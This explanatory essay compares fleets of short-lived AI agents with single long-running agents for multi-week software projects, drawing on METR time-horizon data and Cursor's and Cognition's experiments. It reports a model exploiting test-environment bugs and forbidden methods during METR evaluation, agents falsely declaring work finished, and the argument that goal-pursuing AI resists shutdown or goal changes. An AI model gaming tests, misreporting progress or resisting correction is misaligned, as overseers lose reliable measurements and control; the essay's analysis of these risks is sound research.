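# Many short-lived AI agents or one long-running agent: how long projects get done, and what that rewards in AI systems

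## What is being compared, and why it matters for goal-directed AI

Companies now give AI systems projects that take days or weeks, such as moving a billing program to a new database or building an application from a written specification. A company can split such a project among many AI agents that each run for minutes or hours, or give it all to one agent that runs until the project is done. This is mostly an engineering question about cost, speed and quality, but it also bears on AI safety, where one question is whether commercial competition will produce AI systems that steadily pursue a goal over long periods. If a hundred short-lived agents can finish a two-week project, the demand for two-week projects is a weaker reason to expect such systems.

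### Agents, sessions and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and appends the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next command, until it stops. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) leaves out the loop and counts any AI system with tools that let it act. The loop is worth keeping in the definition because it is the part that can run for a minute or for a fortnight.

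Everything a model can take into account at one step has to fit in its context window, a limited space measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long files and tool results fill this space, and *Building an internal agent*, a series of engineering notes, reports that even a window of 1,047,576 tokens can run out. Quality also slips before the window is full. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which the model recalls the window's contents less accurately as the number of tokens grows. It attributes this partly to the transformer, the design behind these models, which relates every token to every other. Because n tokens make n² pairs, a window ten times as full has a hundred times as many pairs.

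A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own transcript, the record of what it has read and written. The harness is the software around the model that starts and restarts it, gives it tools and stores its files. Each new session starts with an empty transcript. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

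When the context window fills up, the harness can compact or reset. In compaction, the model summarises the earlier part of the session and the same agent continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in the summary, discards redundant tool output, and also retains the five files it opened most recently. In a context reset, the session ends and a fresh agent starts from a written handoff, usually notes, a task list and the code itself. A reset loses more information, but it can fix a problem that compaction doesn't. Claw Times reports that an Anthropic harness of April 2026 used resets to stop models from wrapping up their work too early as the window filled, which they did even with compaction.

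Using many short-lived agents differs less from using one long-running agent than the names suggest, because in both cases the model continues from a summary and has lost the full record. Anthropic's own usage is inconsistent. Its account of Claude playing Pokémon describes "the agent" reading its notes after a context reset and continuing, as though it were still the same agent. Counting a reset as the end of one agent and the start of another keeps the terms clear, but this is a convention, and it can determine whether a project had one agent or forty.

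A fleet here is a set of agents that work on parts of one project at the same time. Usually a planner agent divides the project into bounded tasks and assigns each one to a worker agent, which ends when its task is done. *Single vs Multi-Agent System?* (2025) compares the single agent to one focused worker who does a job from start to finish, and the multi-agent system to a team under a lead.

### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

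"Long-running" can refer to how long the work would take a person, how long one session runs, how long the project runs, or how long something keeps the goal. The best-known measurement concerns people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent has a given chance of success, most often 50%. For most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

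P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. With b equal to 1, the agent would succeed four times in five on tasks a quarter as long. The 50% is an average over tasks of very different kinds. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

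Measured time horizons rose quickly in 2026 and became less reliable as they rose. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours at the start of the year. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval is so wide because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours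 if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length, called the time horizon, is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, but the doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's earlier analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.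 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Office work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those derived from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam converted scores from another index to get the METR figures, but their direction fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents are particularly weak at judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,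 and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR states that its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of a work week does not mean that the agent runs for a week. Session length is a separate measure that reflects how people use the product, and most stretches of unattended work in Claude Code last under a minute. The length of a project also depends on things outside the AI system, such as slow tests and people who have to approve a change. The goal may last longer than any of these, in an agent's transcript or in a file that each new agent reads.

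A hypothetical project shows how much the four can differ. A company wants to move its billing system to a new database without changing the amount of any customer's invoice. An engineer new to the code would need 1,200 hours. The project takes two weeks however the company staffs it, because it wants to watch the new system through two weekly billing runs. A fleet could split the work into 100 tasks that would each take a human 12 hours. Each worker would finish its task in three hours, and a planner would start afresh each morning, read the task list, assign work and stop. One long-running agent could also do the project, compacting its context whenever its window fills.

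| | Fleet of one hundred workers | One long-running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time the work would take a person | 12 hours per task, 1,200 in all | 1,200 hours |
| Longest session | 3 hours | 336 hours |
| Project from start to finish | 336 hours | 336 hours |
| Longest that any one agent keeps the goal | 3 hours | 336 hours |
| Time the files keep the goal | 336 hours or more | 336 hours or more |

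The buyer gets the same database in both columns. In the fleet, the project lasts 112 times as long as the longest session, and the human time is 400 times as long as that session.

METR's definition of a task excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By this definition, the billing migration is a 1,200-hour task if its parts constrain one another throughout, but a 12-hour task done a hundred times if it divides cleanly into independent parts. The undivided migration is thirty times as long as a horizon of about 40 hours, while each 12-hour piece fits well within it. A company using today's models therefore has a strong reason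 to look for ways to divide the project, though how often real projects can be divided this way is an open question.

### From the demand for long projects to coherent goals

The argument that gives the comparison its weight has three steps:

1. Buyers want long projects done.
2. Long projects need a system that holds a goal from beginning to end.
3. So competition among developers favours AI systems that coherently pursue goals.

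The conclusion matters for safety because a system that steadily pursues almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent others from changing the goal, since all of these help it succeed. If the goal is slightly wrong, these tendencies make it harder to correct. A system that does what a task asks and then stops is much less worrying in this respect.

Coherence has a fairly exact meaning in decision theory. A pattern of choices is coherent if a single ranking of outcomes and a single set of probabilities would make every choice the best available. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. One condition is that preferences do not run in a circle. A person who prefers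 A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what he started with and less money. Coherence over time also requires that later actions do not undo earlier ones unless something new has come to light. The definition rules out some behaviour only if the goals concern something definite, such as the state of the invoices at the end of the fortnight, because someone can make up a utility function that any given behaviour maximises. An AI system is coherent in this sense if it acts over time as if pursuing one stable set of goals, without its own actions working against each other.

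Engineers use the same word for something weaker. Anthropic writes that long tasks require agents to maintain "coherence, context, and goal-directed behavior" once the work outgrows the context window. In context, this means keeping track of the work, such as remembering which bugs are still open and not repeating finished work. It is a weaker claim than the argument's second step, despite the similar wording. An agent might keep track of its work for two weeks because a task list and a set of tests keep correcting it, yet have no stable goals beyond the current task. The argument needs a link between keeping track of work and having stable goals, and only evidence about the models can show whether training for long projects creates that link.

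The fleet objection applies to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a long project needs a system that holds its goal throughout. In the billing example, the worker that converts one table has to be competent for three hours. It can read the rule about invoices in a file, and it doesn't need to care about the migration the next morning, when it no longer exists. If most valuable projects can be done this way, buyers can have all the long projects they want while developers compete on how reliably their models do small tasks. However, "a system" might mean the whole fleet. If one worker renames a field and another changes it back, the fleet is incoherent even though each worker did its task properly. A well-run fleet avoids this, and may then pursue one goal for two weeks even though no agent in it does.

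Defenders of using many short-lived agents argue that most long projects divide into short, bounded tasks, so the market mainly rewards systems that do such tasks well. Defenders of the single long-running agent argue that the parts of a serious project constrain one another so closely that one agent has to keep track of the whole history, and that the market will pay for agents that can. A third view is that the number of agents matters little, because the goal persists in the specifications, tests, task lists and the planners that read them, even as individual agents come and go.

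## The case for many short-lived agents

People who build fleets usually start from the complaint that single agents drift. After some hours, the agent loses sight of what the project was for, gets stuck in one corner of it, or announces that it has finished when it hasn't. Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI coding tools company Cursor who ran the best-known experiments with large fleets, offers an explanation in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026). Lin pictures a big task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small concrete jobs at the leaves. An agent working alone has to do each job while its context also holds the goal, the branches in between and its current position, so it has to trade doing the job well against keeping track of the goal. A fleet divides the work between a planner that never writes code and workers that never plan. This keeps details from filling the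 planner's context and lets each worker use its whole context for one narrow job. Lin presents this as a conjecture, but it fits the "context rot" that Anthropic describes.

A fresh context also helps with checking work. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from a talk by Clement Pang, who builds Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. Pang has found that code reviewers that never saw the discussion behind a change regularly spot an option the original agent had not considered. His long-running agents can also brief a fresh agent and stop, instead of compacting their context. These are one builder's impressions, but they explain why some engineers see a short life as an advantage and not just a limit.

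### Accuracy, time and memory

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made the general case in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). It expected systems of many agents to become nearly universal as tasks got longer. Several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem, which raises accuracy when nobody can foresee the steps to a solution. Running subtasks in parallel gets them done sooner, which suits impatient users and lets AI developers test changes to their models faster. Parallel agents also make better use of memory.

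The memory gain takes some explaining. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in its context, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and it grows with the context. If one agent does five independent subtasks in a row, then by the fifth it still carries the stored results of the first four, which it no longer needs. Suppose that each of k subtasks takes L tokens and that all of them depend on S tokens of common background, such as a specification. The average number of earlier tokens that the model has to take into account for each new one is then

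one agent: S + kL/2

separate workers: S + L/2

With five subtasks and no common background, the single agent carries five times as much. The ratio falls to 2.3 if the background is as long as one subtask, and to 1.2 if it is ten times as long. Splitting the work therefore saves a lot when the subtasks have little in common, but saves little when every agent first has to read a long shared background.

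Vendors advertise much larger savings. Doubleword, which publishes its own swarm software, ran a security audit of 512 source files with a fleet of agents and measured 5.6 million tokens, costing about $6.70. It projects that one agent with a long context would use about 300 million tokens for the same audit, costing about $300. But a single agent that took notes and cleared its context between files would need far fewer tokens than one that kept everything in context.

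Epoch AI concedes that cost counts against its forecast. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from using more tokens, and Anthropic's research system, Epoch AI's main example, used 3.75 times as many as a single agent. Epoch AI expects buyers to accept this cost more readily in coding, where better work is worth a lot of money, than in consumer products. It also concedes that the gains are large only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context, and that nobody knows what fraction of tasks split this way. It believes that most economically relevant tasks do, partly because agents can pass each other some context when they need to. The forecast depends mostly on this belief, but Epoch AI offers no measurement to support it.

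Another of Epoch AI's predictions has held up better. It expected models that learn in training how to divide work to replace hand-written roles, such as a "search" agent and a "citations" agent. The Chinese company Moonshot has since trained a model to do this, as Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes.

### Retrying only what failed

A fleet can redo a failed piece and leave the rest alone. The hypothetical billing migration has a hundred tasks of 12 hours each. On METR's success curve, with a horizon of 40 hours and b equal to 1, an agent would complete a 12-hour task about 77% of the time and the undivided 1,200-hour migration about 3% of the time. The second number is an extrapolation, because METR has no tasks nearly that long.

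Dividing the project is not enough by itself, and on these numbers it lowers the chance of success. If failures are independent, the chance that all hundred tasks succeed at the first attempt is 0.77 to the hundredth power, far below one in a billion. But if a test catches each failure and the planner then assigns a new worker, each task needs 1.3 attempts on average, and the company's migration takes about 130 worker runs.

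So the argument depends on tests catching the failures. A failure that no test catches stays in the code, and some failures don't belong to any one task, as when two workers solve the same problem in incompatible ways. Retrying also helps less when the task itself is the problem. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a new worker would do no better on those unless the planner divided the task again. A single agent can also test and redo its work. The fleet's advantage is that the new worker starts without the failed attempt in its context, while the other workers keep working.

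### Twenty agents with one to-do list

Cursor's experiments show how hard it was to get these benefits in practice. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes first asking one agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to write a detailed plan for a browser engine, and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, often stopped to declare success, and got stuck on complicated details. Lin then had the agent map out which jobs depended on which, and started agents on the jobs by hand. This got more done, but the results weren't much better, because the agents couldn't communicate.

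OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed instructions more precisely, and with them the system could build a simple browser without support for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Lin then moved to a fleet because one agent would have taken far too long to build a complete engine, and because Cursor wanted to know whether ten times the computing power would produce ten times the progress. The better models had already reduced the drift, so the main remaining problem was speed. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence for the argument about fresh contexts than for the argument about time.

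Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design for many agents in which all had equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, each had to take a lock before writing to the file and release it afterwards. But agents held the lock too long, never released it, tried to take it when they already had it, or wrote to the file without it. Some failed while holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

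More agents would not have helped. By Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, if a share s of the work has to happen one agent at a time, n agents speed up a project by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s, the share of the work that can't be done in parallel, is between 30% and 47%, twenty agents do the work of two or three. Even a thousand agents would do the work of three or four at most. Many of Cursor's later changes removed points where agents had to wait for each other.

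Lin next tried optimistic concurrency control, a method from database engineering. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust than the lock. Drawing on work at the company Chroma on a shared memory for agents, Escriva points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that the method can be wasteful when the writer is an AI agent. A database can easily repeat a failed write, while an agent may have to redo minutes of reasoning that someone has already paid for. Cursor's file held only the state of the tasks, so a failed write wasted less work.

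The bigger problem was which tasks the agents chose. Without a hierarchy, they avoided anything difficult and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a feature work from end to end. They stayed busy for long stretches without moving the project forward. Competence at small tasks was not enough, because somebody has to pick the tasks with the whole project in view.

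The result covers only the models of late 2025 and one way of coordinating them, so it doesn't show that direct coordination can never work. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the company's coding tool Antigravity now offers a swarm of named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's next design gave the agents different jobs. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. A worker took one task, ignored the rest of the project, and pushed its changes to the shared code when done. At the end of each cycle, a separate judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reported in January 2026 that this had solved most of the coordination problems and kept any single agent from getting tunnel vision.

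The February account describes more of the failures. In an early version, the planner wrote the whole plan and handed it to an executor, a lead agent that started the workers and was responsible for completing the plan. The judge ran after the executor finished. The system could move only as fast as its slowest worker, and because the planning came first, it adjusted poorly to new problems. Lin therefore had the executor do the planning too, let it run continuously, and dropped the judge. To prevent drift, Cursor had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them and compact their context, and it gave them standing reminders of their task.

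This continuous executor went to sleep at random, wrote code that it should have delegated, would not start more than a few narrow tasks, and reported that it was finished when it wasn't. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once and listed nine of them, from planning and research to reviewing code and merging the results. The episode is some of the best evidence in Cursor's reports for separating planning from the work, since the agent failed despite the notes, summaries and reminders, but it is an anecdote about one prompt and the models of that winter.

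In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for. It writes no code and has no information about which agents pick up its tasks. When part of the project is big enough, the planner starts a sub-planner with full responsibility for that part, and the sub-planner can start others in turn. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other agents while it works. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the work a single handoff covering what it did, where it departed from the task, and any findings or concerns. The planner can then revise its plans. Reports of problems can reach higher-level planners this way without all the agents having to confer.

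Cursor also removed two checks that all work had to pass. The first was an integrator, an agent that checked quality and combined the workers' changes. With hundreds of workers and only one integrator, work piled up, and the workers turned out to be able to resolve conflicts themselves. The second was a rule that every commit (a saved change to the shared code) had to be fully correct. Under that rule, one typo could halt the system, as many agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Cursor began to let small errors through. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but adds that a release would need a separate copy of the code that an agent cleans up first.

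It is hard to tell from this how much the judge and the fresh cycles contributed, because Lin presented the browser in January as a test of the design with a judge, then in February described a week-long run of a design that had dropped the judge. Cursor had not eliminated drift. Lin wrote in January that the system still needed periodic fresh starts.

### The browser and its critics

The main demonstration was the browser, which Cursor called FastRender. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that the number of agents running at once peaked at about 2,000, with roughly 300 on each machine (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Cursor gives a peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour. The public repository held nearly 30,000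 commits, an average of fewer than 180 an hour even if all of them were made that week.

During the interview, Lin showed a screen of statistics for one machine. After 46 hours, the machine had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished, and its agents had read 12.9 billion tokens and written 0.5 billion. If about 111 tasks had been in progress throughout, the average task had already run for more than half a day, so these agents were short-lived only compared with the whole project.

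In another experiment, a fleet of agents moved Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two frameworks for building web interfaces. The migration took more than three weeks and involved 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new code passed Cursor's automated tests and early checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. A migration is arguably a better test than a browser because the old version shows what the new one has to do. The January project whose code Cursor had merged was smaller. Lin wrote that "a long-running agent" had made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster.

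Criticism of the browser came within days. The pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reports in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to build it produced 34 errors and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor soon released a version that built, with instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got it running and found that Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. One would expect broken builds from a system that tolerates errors when nobody has done the final clean-up.

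The browser was also not built entirely "from scratch", because the agents used an existing library for page layout and another for running JavaScript. They then switched JavaScript off while they worked on other parts. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't named the libraries the agents had to avoid. The instructions for a later run named them, which fixed the problem.

The code was poor by ordinary standards. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm sells the software that produced these scores, but it applies the same models to tens of thousands of other systems. It estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as the same change to good code. Lin had written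 that new agents could still understand the code and make progress. Both claims may be true, but the parts of FastRender depend heavily on one another, and a fleet needs parts that workers can change separately.

Software Improvement Group also estimates that the code represents 110 person-years of work, but that figure measures volume, which turned out to be a bad guide to achievement. In response to Cursor, embedding-shapes built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of the 1.6 million he counts for FastRender, and that the result was "a very solid basic renderer". The comparison isn't fair to Cursor, whose agents attempted much more and had no skilled engineer guiding them, but it does mean that displaying a web page is no evidence that the job needed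 2,000 agents.

Nobody outside Cursor knows what the browser cost. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, or several million dollars at list prices. Cursor's staff made modest claims for the browser. Lin told Willison that they never meant it for real use, and engineer Jonas Nelle told Fortune that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". In that Fortune article, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) called such systems buggy, incomplete and expensive and raised security concerns. By July Lin also wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

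Cursor has a commercial interest in this research, since it began selling a product based on it in February 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* promises "production-ready output" based on tests that it summarizes without figures. Some of the evidence, such as the long list of designs that failed, is more persuasive because it comes from a seller. As for the benefits, outsiders can confirm that a fleet of agents worked on one body of code for about a week and produced something that runs. Anthropic's C compiler, which Willison (2026) compared to FastRender, is a similar case from a different company.

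### Better fleets since the summer of 2026

The old system had failed to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from 835 pages of documentation. In July, Lin returned to the task. Cursor ran its old and new fleets with the same models for the same time and graded them on tests the agents did not know about. After four hours, the new fleet passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new fleet eventually passed all of them.

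The old fleet's worst run, with the model Grok 4.5, shows how a fleet can fail while every agent in it is busy. It made 68,000 commits in less than two hours, about 70 times the new fleet's pace, before Cursor stopped it. It also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where two agents had changed the same code in different ways. One file, which 1,173 agents had edited, accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts. Planners that had no information about each other built the same things separately, and the program ended up with three different packages for SQL, the database query language. The new fleet had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Lin had reported minimal conflicts on the browser in January, so that success was evidently due in part to the task.

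With better coordination, the fleets also wrote much less code. When Anthropic's Fable 5 was the planner, both the old and new fleets eventually passed the full set of tests, but the new fleet wrote 9,908 lines compared with the old fleet's 64,305.

Lin argues that few moments in a large project need the best available model, and that once a strong planner has turned a vague goal into explicit instructions, cheaper models only have to follow them. A fleet that used GPT-5.5 throughout cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. When Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5, a cheap model made by Cursor, did the work, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Cursor profits if customers believe Lin's argument, but the difference in cost is hard to dismiss. It suggests that buyers will want a few planners with good judgment and cheap workers that follow instructions.

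Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone on the same task, but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusion about their quality beyond expecting both models to do well. The SQLite results therefore show that a well-organised fleet beats a badly organised one, but not whether a fleet beats a single agent. Lin suspects that fleets benefit more from what each agent can leave out of its context than from working in parallel. If so, a single agent that managed its context as strictly might get much of the same benefit, but more slowly.

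Fleets of agents do best on work that is already divided into separate tasks. Cursor gave a fleet 235 separate problems in speeding up programs for graphics chips. A planner assigned the problems and moved workers between them based on the results, and the fleet solved all 235 in a single run. On more ordinary projects, people still do much of the coordination. *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 2026) describes an application built in 78 hours with seven agents in parallel sessions, each with its own area, such as retrieval, user accounts or coordination. A head agent meant the developer didn't have to talk to each one, but the developer still spent 20 to 24 hours on the project.

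Cursor has also kept looking for models that stay on task. In January Lin praised GPT-5.2 for "keeping focus, avoiding drift" over long runs and complained that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 also planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. This fits the design, in which the root planner has to keep track of the whole project while a worker needs no memory of it after finishing its task.

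Cursor's newer products make that role more important. In Projects, which Cursor launched in September, the customer talks to one coordinator that writes no code and assigns tasks to other agents, up to thousands of them. Lindh writes in *Introducing Projects* that a Project keeps its context over months of work in a set of files that all its agents share and add to. Since November, several people can work in the same Project, each with a coordinator, and the coordinators can agree on whose change goes first. Khandelwal describes in *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* how an engineer at Cursor took over on-call duty from a colleague. The engineer's coordinator already had the open incidents, the unfinished work and the list of channels to watch, and it continued the work after checking in with the engineer.

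## The case for one agent working continuously

Cursor's old fleet ended up with three SQL packages because several planners each reasonably decided that the program needed one. Walden Yan had described this kind of failure in June 2025, in an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes Devin, an AI software engineer. He argued that agents building parts of one thing at the same time keep making small decisions that nobody asked for and that the other agents can't see. He proposed using a single agent instead, which does the work in order with everything it has done so far in its context.

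### The Flappy Bird example

*Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the two principles behind the essay. One is to share full traces (the whole record of what an agent has read and done), not just individual messages. The other is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

Yan illustrates them with Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. Suppose a planner splits the work of building a copy into two tasks, one for the bird and one for the background with its pipes. The worker on the background misreads its task and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other worker makes a bird that doesn't fit Flappy Bird either, and the planner has to combine the two.

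According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, giving both workers the original request along with their own tasks isn't enough to fix this in practice, because a real request usually comes out of a long exchange with the user. By the time the planner divides the work, it has asked questions, read files and settled on an approach, and all of this affects what each task means.

Suppose the planner also hands over its full trace. Both workers now understand the request, but neither can see what the other is doing. Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that the bird, the background and the pipes still have to match in style and scale. If one worker draws in coarse pixels and the other in smooth curves, the game will look wrong even though neither made a mistake.

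The remaining option is to start the second agent only after the first has finished, and to give it the first one's full history. Yan recommends this in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the record of a session held that September. A chain of agents that each inherit the full history of the previous one is hard to distinguish from a single agent. The argument therefore favors a single agent that never divides its context, although this means that no work happens in parallel.

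A little arithmetic shows why the problem gets worse on large projects. Suppose two parts of a project share d choices that nobody has written down, and two workers make the same choice with probability p each time, independently. Then

P(no conflict) = p^d

If two workers agree on each shared choice 95% of the time, they have only a 36% chance of agreeing on all of twenty choices. Two copies of one model probably agree more often than two strangers would, because they have the same habits. A good specification also helps, since it leaves fewer choices to the workers. But a planner can only write down the choices it thinks of in advance. In the hypothetical billing migration, one worker might round every line of an invoice to the nearest cent while another rounds only the total. Both could pass their own tests, and some customers' bills would still change by a cent.

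Yan offered no measurements for these claims, and Cognition was selling a single agent at the time. Cursor's results support his explanation of the problem better than they support his solution, a single agent. Cursor's old fleet failed in the way Yan describes, but its new fleet, with the same models and better coordination, eventually passed every test. Engineers can reduce conflicts between agents, and the case for one agent depends on how far they can reduce them.

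### When the record outgrows the window

A single agent's record grows until it no longer fits in the context window. Yan proposed using a separate model to compress the history into the details, events and decisions that will matter later. Cognition trained a smaller model for this, and Yan warned that finding out which details will matter takes a lot of work. Devin also reads the code and writes a plan before it starts. Yan regards this as another way of managing context, because an agent that commits to a structure early has less to summarise repeatedly.

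Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objected that a design with a compression model is itself a multi-agent system. A model that only writes summaries isn't an agent in the usual sense, since it doesn't run in a loop with tools, but the objection does expose a weakness in the advice to share everything. An agent that continues from a summary no longer has the full trace, so a sufficiently long project can't follow that advice.

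For long projects, the principle about conflicting decisions is the stronger half of Yan's case. The compression model writes no code, so it makes no choices about the product while the agent is working. The agent may forget an earlier decision and contradict it, but it can read the code that resulted from that decision, whereas a worker in a fleet can't read code that another worker hasn't written yet.

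Even in 2025, Yan made an exception for reading. At the time, Claude Code used subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) to answer questions about the code, but not to write any. The main agent waited for the answer, and the files the subagent searched never entered the main agent's context. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, used the same distinction between reading and writing to reconcile Yan's essay with Anthropic's account of a multi-agent research system, published the same week. Agents that read different sources seldom interfere with each other's work, but agents that write can produce pieces that don't fit together. In Anthropic's system, many agents gather material and one writes the report.

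Yan also thought agents couldn't simply resolve their conflicts by talking, because the models of 2025 were poor at keeping track of what others know and still need to hear. Engineers who work well with colleagues do this, and Yan expected models to learn it by getting better at communicating with people.

### One writer with advisers

By the following spring, Yan thought some of this had happened. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, an interview with Yan and the developer Cole Murray, Yan says Devin now sometimes tells its users they are wrong. Two agents that have seen different information might therefore work out which of them is right instead of politely agreeing.

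Cognition (2026) announced the revised view on 22 April in Yan's article "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition's blog describes a narrower class of systems "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In these systems, several agents may read, criticise and advise, but only one changes the code.

Code review is the clearest success. When Devin finishes a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, a separate agent called Devin Review checks it for bugs. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises Yan's article, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as security holes or logic errors. Devin fixes the bugs, and the reviewer often finds more when it checks again.

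Cognition sells Devin Review, and its figures don't show how many of the reports are false alarms. If the figures are accurate, Devin on its own leaves an average of more than one severe bug per pull request, which is evidence against using a single agent with no reviewer.

The reviewer gets none of the coder's context, which goes against the earlier advice to share full traces. Cognition's main explanation is context rot. A transformer has a limited number of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Within each head, the weights on those tokens add up to one, so any weight on other text in the window leaves less for a relevant line of code. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's advice to developers, calls context a "finite attention budget". After hours of work, much of the coder's attention goes to failed commands and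 abandoned approaches. The reviewer starts with only the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs.

A reviewer without the instructions also has to work out the code's purpose from the code itself, so it can question things that the coder regards as settled. If the user asked for an insecure way of storing passwords, the coder may comply, while the reviewer reports a security hole. This fits Clement Pang's experience with fresh reviewers.

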